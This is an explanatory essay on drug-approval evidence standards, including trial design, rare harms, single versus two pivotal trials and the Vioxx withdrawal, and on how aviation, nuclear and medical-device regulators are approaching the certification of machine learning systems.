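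The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but approval is easier when the mechanism is understood. Its draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), allows a company to support a trial with evidence about mechanism in some cases, for example when a single faulty gene causes the disease and the drug corrects the fault. If scientists understand neither the disease nor the drug well, the agency may want a stricter statistical test.

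A plausible mechanism can also mislead. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, blocks COX-2, an enzyme found in inflamed tissue, including diseased arteries. According to *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), this raised the possibility that such drugs would protect arteries, but other known effects, such as higher blood pressure, suggested the opposite. It took a trial to settle which prediction was right.

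### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers test a drug first on cells and animals, then on people in three phases. The numbers for each phase come from *Phases of an investigation*, the US rule as published online in the eCFR.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | No people | Strong poisons, and a reasonable starting dose | Harms specific to humans |
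| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 volunteers or patients | How the body handles the drug, and side effects as the dose rises | Whether the drug works, and most uncommon harms |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early evidence of benefit, and common short-term side effects | Small benefits and uncommon harms |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand people | Whether the benefit outweighs the common harms | Rare harms and slow ones |
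| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Rare and late harms | Extra cases of an illness that is already common, unless someone looks for them |

The early phases of clinical trials mainly protect the people in the later ones. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, but passing means only that people tolerate the drug well enough for it to be tested further. Pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, are usually phase 3 trials.

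The company then sends its results to the agency, whose reviewers can catch a faulty analysis, missing data or a claim that the trials do not support, but not a harm that no trial picked up. If they approve the drug, they also finalize the label, which gives the approved use, the dose and the known risks. The label protects patients only if their doctors follow it.

### What each part of a trial protects against

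Under the FDA's rule on trial design, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of a trial is to separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

A control group helps researchers separate a drug's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If 70 out of 100 patients with a cold recover within a week on a new drug, but 68 out of 100 recover without it, the drug may have made little difference. The control patients may take a placebo, a different dose, an existing drug or nothing. Researchers can also use records of past patients, but the rule usually allows this only in special circumstances, such as cancers with high and predictable mortality. Comparisons with an existing drug are hard to interpret when the two drugs do equally well, because either both work or neither does.

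Randomisation keeps the treated and control groups comparable. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases die. If doctors choose who gets the drug and give it to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, 16 of these 100 patients will die. In a control group with 20 mild and 80 severe cases, 34 will die, so the useless drug will seem to have more than halved the death rate.

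Researchers could correct for severity if they had recorded it. But assigning patients randomly also balances the groups, on average, for causes nobody has measured or even thought of. This is a large advantage over a nuclear risk assessment, which covers only the hazards its analysts list. Researchers can still compare only the outcomes that somebody records, however.

Blinding means that patients, and usually the researchers too, do not know who is taking the drug. Without blinding, hope can make patients feel better, and doctors can read improvement into a borderline case. In an example from the FDA's draft, blinding fails because the drug has a noticeable effect that reveals who is taking it. If the trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, those who know they are taking the drug may try harder.

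Finally, researchers have to name the main outcome in advance. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one makes it look good is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

A company free to choose its main outcome afterwards could therefore find a "success" in two out of five trials of useless drugs.

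These protections can weaken during the trial. If many patients drop out, the groups that remain may no longer be comparable, and the FDA may then decide not to count the trial, even if it was randomised and blinded.

### Why trials miss rare harms

If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, it could still affect up to one in 1,000, by the rule of three. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case for typical numbers of people taking the drug.

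| True frequency of the harm | 80 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 6% |

A trial with 3,000 people on the drug would probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, but if two million people later take the drug, that harm will affect about 200 of them.

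One case is often not enough to show that a drug causes harm. A patient's heart attack may have nothing to do with the drug, so researchers have to show that heart attacks are more frequent in the drug group. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack during the trial and the drug doubles that rate. The trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. If the drug raises the rate by half, the trial needs about 7,700 in each group. For a harm that affects one untreated patient in 10,000, detecting a doubling takes about 235,000 in each.

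Most pivotal trials are much smaller than that. They enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). A trial that follows patients for six months cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrols.

### Who has to prove what

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, published by govinfo, requires the company to submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is missing, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA does not have to show that it is dangerous or ineffective. This rule appeals to people who want an FDA-style agency for AI.

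The present standard for effectiveness dates from 1962, when Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. The new law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The Fourth Circuit quotes the definition in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). It requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and the results must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect its label claims.

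The law therefore requires a justified judgement rather than certainty, but it limits the evidence experts can base that judgement on. Under the FDA's rule, uncontrolled studies cannot establish effectiveness by themselves, and isolated case reports do not count. In a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1973, the FDA had withdrawn its approvals for a company's products containing a citrus extract after the company offered no well-controlled studies, according to the legal website Justia.

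The burden of showing that a drug is safe stays with the company after approval. Under the drug law in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the FDA can withdraw a drug when new evidence, taken with the old, means the drug is "not shown to be safe". The agency can act on serious doubt without proof of harm.

The FDA assumes that all drugs have adverse effects, and calls a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label. A drug that suppresses the immune system may therefore be safe for treating leukaemia but far too dangerous for treating hay fever. The approved use is the drug's operating domain, but American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so patients often take medicines outside that domain.

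### One pivotal trial or two?

For decades, the FDA took "substantial evidence" to mean two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997, the law has explicitly allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease or a similar drug.

The agency often used this option. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* examined 92 uses that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2013. Of these, 41 had one pivotal trial, 28 had two, and 23 had three or four. In 2020, more than half of 49 new medicines had only one, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of supporting studies had been one since 2017.

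In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The draft guidance followed in June, after both had left those posts. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as a real change in emphasis that may leave the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. But the statute has not changed, the draft is not binding, and the FDA invited comments on it until 22 September. The agency can still ask for two trials, for example if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial had a weakness.

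Prasad and Makary argue against requiring two trials, though they acknowledge the statistical case for them. An inert drug will pass one trial by luck 250 times in 10,000, and two trials only about 6 times in 10,000. They think this protection mattered more when companies knew little about what they were testing. Researchers can now often check whether a drug reaches its target in the body, so fewer useless drugs get as far as a pivotal trial.

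How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs in pivotal trials work. Suppose each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| One in ten | 20% | 0.7% |

If half the drugs tested work, one trial is fairly good protection, since 2.7% of the drugs that pass will be useless. If only one in ten works, that share rises to a fifth. To bring it back to 2.7% with a single trial, the FDA would need a significance threshold nine times stricter. Its draft allows for this and warns that the usual threshold may not be enough when a drug had little chance of working before the trial. Someone still has to estimate that chance in advance, and a company that has spent years on the drug is likely to be optimistic.

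Requiring a second trial also hurts patients, because more drugs that work will fail. If a working drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, it has an 81% chance of passing both, so the share of working drugs that fail nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

The figure of 6 in 10,000 is correct only if all errors are due to chance. Two trials that use the same poor comparison treatment can mislead in the same way, much as separately written programs can fail on the same input. The FDA's draft therefore treats two trials of different design as potentially more persuasive than an exact repeat. Prasad and Makary are right that one good trial is better than two bad ones, but the FDA could ask for two good ones.

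Their article covers rare harms in less detail. Dropping the second trial can halve the number of people who take a drug before approval. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that a trial large enough to establish a benefit may be too small or too short to judge safety, and that the company may then need a larger, longer or additional one. According to the medical journal publisher AJMC, the new default mainly affects drugs for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs often had a single trial already. The case for one trial seems weakest for common diseases, because millions of people may take the drug, so a rare harm would affect many of them, and they often have other treatments while they wait.

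Former senior officials also had concerns about how the FDA developed and announced the change, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Two agency sources told STAT that nobody had consulted scientific staff about the press release, though Makary said that the staff supported the policy. BioSpace’s *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes an objection that the policy was inconsistent with the FDA’s recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence.

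### Accelerated approval on substitute measures

A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer can take many years. Researchers can often get an answer sooner from a surrogate endpoint, a measurement (such as tumour size or the number of abnormal blood cells) that should predict the benefit patients care about. If earlier research has validated the surrogate, the FDA can grant ordinary approval. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease, and normally expects the company to confirm the benefit afterwards.

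Prasad and Makary give imatinib as an example of success. The FDA approved this leukaemia drug in 2001 based on blood counts, and deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the change is visible in national cancer statistics. Surrogates can also fail badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably believing that these led to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

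*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA had converted 33 to ordinary approval, 8 still had accelerated approval, and 11 had left the market, only two of them for safety reasons. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52, usually by adding a new warning. For half of those 36, the first action came within 2.2 years.

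Converting 33 approvals is a decent record for decisions based on early evidence, but patients had been taking the 11 drugs that left the market. Conversion also doesn't always mean that a drug extends life, because the FDA accepts surrogates for ordinary approval too. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals for additional uses that relied on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

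### What turns up after approval

Once a drug is on sale, the main source of warnings is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors and patients tell the authorities about suspected side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. The system works best for harms that are both rare and strange. If a healthy 25-year-old's liver fails, the doctor will look for an unusual cause, but few doctors will suspect a painkiller when a 75-year-old has a heart attack.

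The FDA can also require new studies, or a company can commit to them. But *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of the 110 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 had no requirement or commitment for new clinical studies.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known measure of the safety problems that trials miss. It covered all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them to early 2017. For 71 drugs (32%), the agency later had to act on a new safety problem. There were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label), 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first such event was 4.2 years.

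The rate was about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval, and nearly twice as high for drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline. It was less than half as high for drugs whose review took under 200 days. A fast review does not seem dangerous in itself, perhaps because reviewers need less time for drugs with clear evidence. An approaching deadline is more worrying, although difficult cases may both take longer to review and have more problems.

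The 32% is a bad result if approval is supposed to mean that the agency knows a drug's harms. If approval is instead a decision to start using the drug while collecting more evidence, most of those 71 cases show the system working as intended, and only three of the 222 drugs proved harmful enough to be withdrawn. However, Downing and colleagues could count only the harms that somebody had noticed, and more appear with time. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years, and that half of such warnings come more than seven years after launch.

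### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Older painkillers can cause dangerous stomach bleeding, and Vioxx was meant to avoid this. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with the older drug naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems.

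Patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks, about 0.5% against 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The researchers favoured the second explanation, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But if Vioxx did not cause heart attacks, naproxen must have prevented about four out of five, much more than aspirin does. Because there were few heart attacks in the trial, the results could also fit some harm from Vioxx combined with a smaller benefit from naproxen.

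Merck submitted these results to the FDA in June 2000. Scientists urged the agency to ask for further safety trials, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, but the FDA asked only for label precautions, which appeared in April 2002.

The trial that ended Vioxx's sales had a different purpose. Merck wanted to know whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Bresalier and colleagues report that researchers recruited 2,586 people aged 40 or over who had recently had a polyp removed, at 108 centres in 29 countries. A computer randomly assigned 1,287 to take 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 to take an identical-looking placebo, for three years. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Outside committees, who also did not know, used definitions fixed in advance to decide which suspected heart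 attacks, strokes and other clots were genuine.

| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed clot-related event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patients per year | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The risk of clot-related events was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug. *Effects of aspirin and non-aspirin nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that Vioxx reduced the risk of new polyps, which was the purpose of the trial, by 24%. But one extra clot-related event for every 140 or so patients treated for a year was too much harm for people who were mostly well.

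An ordinary pivotal trial would have had little chance of finding this risk. With 500 patients in each group for six months, the same rates would have produced about four events on Vioxx and two on placebo. VIGOR was large enough to suggest a problem but had no placebo group. The polyp trial had a placebo group, lasted three years and included a careful count of heart attacks, so it could settle the question.

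Bresalier and colleagues reported that the risk rose only after 18 months, which suggested that short-term users were safe, but they had not planned that comparison in advance. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included follow-up after patients had stopped the drug and used slightly different outcomes. It counted 59 events with rofecoxib and 34 with placebo, and found that the relative risk changed little over time, which is compatible with harm from early on.

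More than 80 million people took Vioxx. Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied the trial's excess of 16 heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients to all 80 million, and calculated that the drug could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. This is probably too high, because the trial patients took the drug for about two and a half years on average and many people took it only briefly for acute pain, but even a tenth of that figure would be 130,000.

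The same researchers asked whether British doctors' records could have revealed the danger sooner. They compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference became statistically significant with three years of data. The researchers also compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with that patient's earlier use. This way they found an 83% higher risk, and the result became significant after two years, in 2001.

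That would have been three years before the withdrawal. But the two methods gave different estimates of the size of the risk, and the second can exaggerate it when a drug is new and its sales are rising, because patients are then more likely to be taking it later than earlier. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. An agency that monitors thousands of drugs for hundreds of illnesses would get many false alarms at the same significance level. Still, by 2001 the FDA had the VIGOR results and a specific reason to check this drug for this harm, so searching health records would have been well worthwhile.

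### The complaint about delay

The Vioxx case supports more caution, but delaying a good drug also harms people. If 500,000 people have a disease and a new drug would save one in 100 of them each year, 10,000 people whom the drug would have saved die during a two-year trial. Nobody can tell which patients those were, whereas the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue. Critics argue that officials who are blamed only for approving bad drugs will demand too much evidence.

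Prasad and Makary made a version of this complaint while they were senior FDA officials. They estimated that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and that bringing a new drug to market takes well over seven years on average. The FDA's draft guidance also treats the delay or rejection of an effective treatment as a risk, and notes that many patients with severe diseases would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. Economists have argued since the 1970s that the 1962 law sharply reduced the number of new drugs. Defenders of the law reply that the decline had already begun, and that some of the drugs that never reached the market would not have worked.

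These figures show that trials are slow and expensive, but not how many people die because of the delay. The example's 10,000 deaths assume that the drug works, which people learn only from the trial. If one in ten such drugs works, the expected loss from waiting is 1,000 lives per drug, before subtracting the harm that the other nine would have done. Waiting may still be the worse choice for a fatal disease with no treatment, but probably not for another arthritis painkiller, because patients already have alternatives.

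The FDA has long treated drugs for serious diseases differently. According to *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, the share of new drugs that went through at least one special programme, such as accelerated approval or priority review, rose from 35% in 1995–1997 to 64% in 2015–2017. The critics therefore already have much of what they wanted for these diseases.

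Some delays also have little to do with gathering evidence about patients. *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data the agency needs before a first trial in people. In September the FDA launched a pilot programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to start such trials sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Unlike dropping a second trial, cutting unnecessary paperwork gets a drug to patients sooner without giving up evidence about it.

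## How have these regulators treated machine learning in their own fields?

Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators already deal with machine learning systems, though nearly all of these have one narrow task, such as recommending a cruising altitude or finding eye disease in a photograph. They are an easier case than a general-purpose model, so a method that fails on them will probably fail on a chatbot too. Even a method that works on them may do so only because the task is narrow.

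### Why DO-178C breaks on a neural network

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. This tracing fails for a neural network, which computes its answer by multiplying its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adding up the results, and repeating this through several layers. Training sets the weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that people cannot interpret individual weights, so engineers cannot link them to requirements.

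Test coverage also stops being useful. Every input exercises every part of the network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Suppose a very small network recommends an altitude by multiplying the aircraft's mass by one number and the tailwind by another, then adding the results, but training has given the number for tailwind the wrong sign. A test with no wind runs every line of the program and still produces the right answer.

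A wrong number can go unnoticed in an ordinary program in the same way. But much of the program's behaviour depends on decisions written into its code, and coverage measurements show whether tests have exercised those decisions. By contrast, nearly all of a network's behaviour depends on its numbers.

DO-178C still works for the code that runs a neural network. Engineers can trace that code to the requirement "run this network correctly" and test it thoroughly, but these checks don't show whether the network was trained well. In 2021, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, described the gaps in traditional methods in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that those methods were not enough on their own.

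### Learning assurance in Europe

The European agency EASA wants developers to apply assurance to a network's training as well as its code. It calls this learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the network performs as required and handles inputs it was not trained on.

Developers first define the operating domain, then collect data that represent it and check that the labels are right. They keep separate data for training, tuning and the final test. After training, they measure how well the network does on the test data and how much its outputs change when the input changes slightly. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft, so they also have to show that the conversion has not made the network perform worse.

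EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs than it did in the test. The simplest limit applies to a finished network and $n$ independent test cases that nobody used to build it. With 95% confidence,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

If a network gets 2% of 10,000 test cases wrong, its true error rate is at most about 3.2%. That may be good enough for a system that offers advice. If the network makes no errors, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 3 in 10,000, which is still far too high for a flight-control system.

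The test cases also have to be independent. Video images from one landing show the same runway in the same weather, so a cautious analyst would count landings rather than images. A camera that films the last minute of each landing at 30 frames a second will collect a million images in about 560 landings. If the network makes no errors, counting landings supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than one landing in about 185, while counting images would suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million.

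Developers also need something to replace the missing links between requirements and weights. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, reports that the agency treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for these links. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred in conditions for which they had tested the network. This is a reasonable substitute if they can describe those conditions completely. For a camera, they would have to list sun angle, rain, dirt on the lens, unusual runway markings and anything else that affects the picture, and they may not think of everything.

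### What EASA proposes to allow

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed binding rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

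The proposal limits, at least initially, how dangerous a learned system's failure may be, and it bars systems from learning in service. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that developers would train new versions on the ground and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Applied strictly, the objection to black boxes would exclude most neural networks from such work, because nobody can follow their calculations in detail. EASA asks for less, namely an explanation that pilots can use and a more technical one for engineers.

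The second document is a concept paper, which has no legal force. Earlier editions covered AI that assists people or works alongside them. The June 2026 edition, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) rates systems from 0 to 3 by how much authority people give them. This scale is separate from the software levels. A system that only gives advice can still be dangerous if its advice is wrong and the pilot has no time to check it.

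According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the June edition covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their role may be. It excludes artificial general intelligence because no one can currently certify it. It would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for a software level one step lower than usual, except where a failure could be catastrophic. Drug agencies weigh benefits against harms in much the same way, which requires estimating both. A system that prevents ten accidents and causes one is worth having, but testing has trouble establishing how many accidents a system will cause.

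### The American route and the Collins adviser

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. When a company proposes a system that the existing rules don't fit, the company and the agency agree on what evidence will be enough and record it in an "issue paper". In its 2024 roadmap, the agency calls for starting with low-risk functions and distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Only learned systems are eligible for early approval.

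Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, went first with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper. The method applies at level D, the lowest level that requires any assurance work, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

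Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry speaker, Ford, who calls this starting small. Ford argues that assurance does not need reinventing, because engineers can verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

The Collins case supports Ford for functions like this one, where an older algorithm can calculate a good answer and engineers can compare the network with it on as many inputs as they like. Nobody has such an algorithm for deciding whether a blurred shape ahead is another aircraft. Level D also spares developers the hardest problem, measuring code coverage, which DO-178C requires only at level C and above. The case therefore shows that the FAA can approve a way of certifying a neural network when developers do not have to measure code coverage.

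### The disputed standard

An international standard could replace these separate agreements. EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on one since 2019, under the names ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), mention about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and give a publication date of June 2026. But in late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

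The first edition will cover only networks at level C and below that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there was no agreement on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels either. The committee describes its restriction as a precaution against the risks of a new technology. The rule of three suggests another reason to stop at level C. The table gives the failure-free hours needed to support each limit at 95% confidence, assuming that the learned function could cause the failure by itself.

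| Software level | Limit on the failure, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A company could easily collect 3,000 hours of realistic test data, and could collect 300,000 with a large fleet or a good simulator. At levels A and B, it would need to trust the development process far more, and there is no long record of well-made neural networks in aircraft to justify doing so.

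The FAA objects that the draft puts too much weight on how developers make a network and too little on evaluating the finished one. It wants applicants to set requirements for the finished network and show that the network meets them. These requirements would cover how closely the network's answers match the data, how large an error to expect in use and with what confidence, how the network reacts to small changes in the input, what it does outside its operating domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

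The FAA makes this complaint even though it has approved ordinary software by its development process for decades. Martyn Thomas made nearly the same criticism of DO-178B in 2005, but the FAA has a better reason for it here. Reviewers of ordinary software can check whether the code meets the requirements. With a neural network they can inspect the data, but good data do not guarantee a good network.

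The committee can reply that its draft already requires measured performance. The FAA's tests also depend on process, because a test result means little unless the test data resemble real flights, and a reviewer can judge that only by looking at how the data were collected. The two sides seem to disagree more about emphasis than principle. The committee's slides are less convincing where they describe a deployed network as simply software that is either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A network with an expected error of 1% is not correct in DO-178C's sense, and somebody has to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

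The FAA has also funded research on a different approach, in which developers argue from explicit premises that the finished system has a few broad properties, instead of working through a long list of objectives. Paul, Prince and colleagues tried this on a system that uses AI to line an aircraft up with a runway. The approach would make weak premises easier to find, though developers would still need evidence for them.

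There is no known approval of a neural network at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun warnings and then traffic detection as the likely first uses. Both would mainly warn pilots, who would remain in control.

### Nuclear power: principles without a test case

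Nuclear regulators have written about learned systems but have rarely had to assess one in an important role. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start with established nuclear engineering practice, divide tasks between people and the AI, and design the plant to tolerate an AI failure. They also advise developers to manage the system throughout its life and document the case for its safety. These principles create no new legal requirements.

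Most of this would be good advice for any computer system. It is harder to estimate a neural network's failure probability for a probabilistic risk assessment. The network's error rate depends on how closely the situation resembles its training data, and there are few data on accidents. Developers can simulate accidents, but then the network's reliability depends on the simulator.

The British approach to Sizewell B offers a way round this. Regulators limited the reliability that the owner could claim for the software and required a second, simpler system. They could treat a neural network the same way. If the network could start an emergency shutdown but could not prevent the conventional system from starting one, the owner would need to claim almost no reliability for it, and its main danger would be unnecessary shutdowns. But if the network could delay or cancel a shutdown, its mistakes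 could disable the protection.

The known uses so far are more modest. In November 2024 the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI tool that helps staff search the plant's documents. The tool does not operate equipment, though a wrong answer could still mislead an engineer. No power reactor is known to rely on a learned system for emergency shutdown. The nuclear principles therefore remain largely untested, while the FDA has accepted more than a thousand medical devices that use AI.

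### Medical devices and agreed changes

The FDA regulates medical software as a device, under different rules from those for drugs. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Manufacturers can often show this with a study on stored images, without a randomised trial. Many of these devices flag something on a scan for a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis.

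A few machine learning devices have a larger role. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. The manufacturer had tested it in a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

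A screening system that misses one case in eight can be worthwhile, even though that miss rate would be unacceptable in a flight control system, because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist and those who test negative are told to return in a year. The authorisation covered a fixed version of the software, used with a particular camera on adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

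A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine learning systems, which developers can often improve by training them on more data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

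In its final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol would specify where the images come from, how the company will test the new version, and what score it must reach. If the new version missed that score, the company could not release it to hospitals under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to turn software for finding broken ribs into software for finding tumours, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

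The FDA's approval then covers the procedure for updating a product as well as the product itself. The NRC has proposed something similar for the calculation methods of nuclear plants. This works if the tests in the plan are good enough to catch a bad update, but repeated testing can make them less reliable, just as measuring many outcomes can make a useless drug look effective. If each unacceptable update independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

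A good protocol must therefore limit the number of attempts or use fresh test data, and must keep developers from tuning the software to the test. The plans can also cover automatic updates, so the FDA allows more freedom here than EASA, which wants people to control each new version.

### Generative AI in medicine

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into this system. A program that looks for rib fractures has a small set of possible answers, which researchers can compare with experts' diagnoses, but one that talks to patients can produce an almost unlimited number of replies, and experts may disagree about which are good. A manufacturer may also build on another company's language model, and it cannot describe the model's next version in a change plan if the supplier decides what that version will be.

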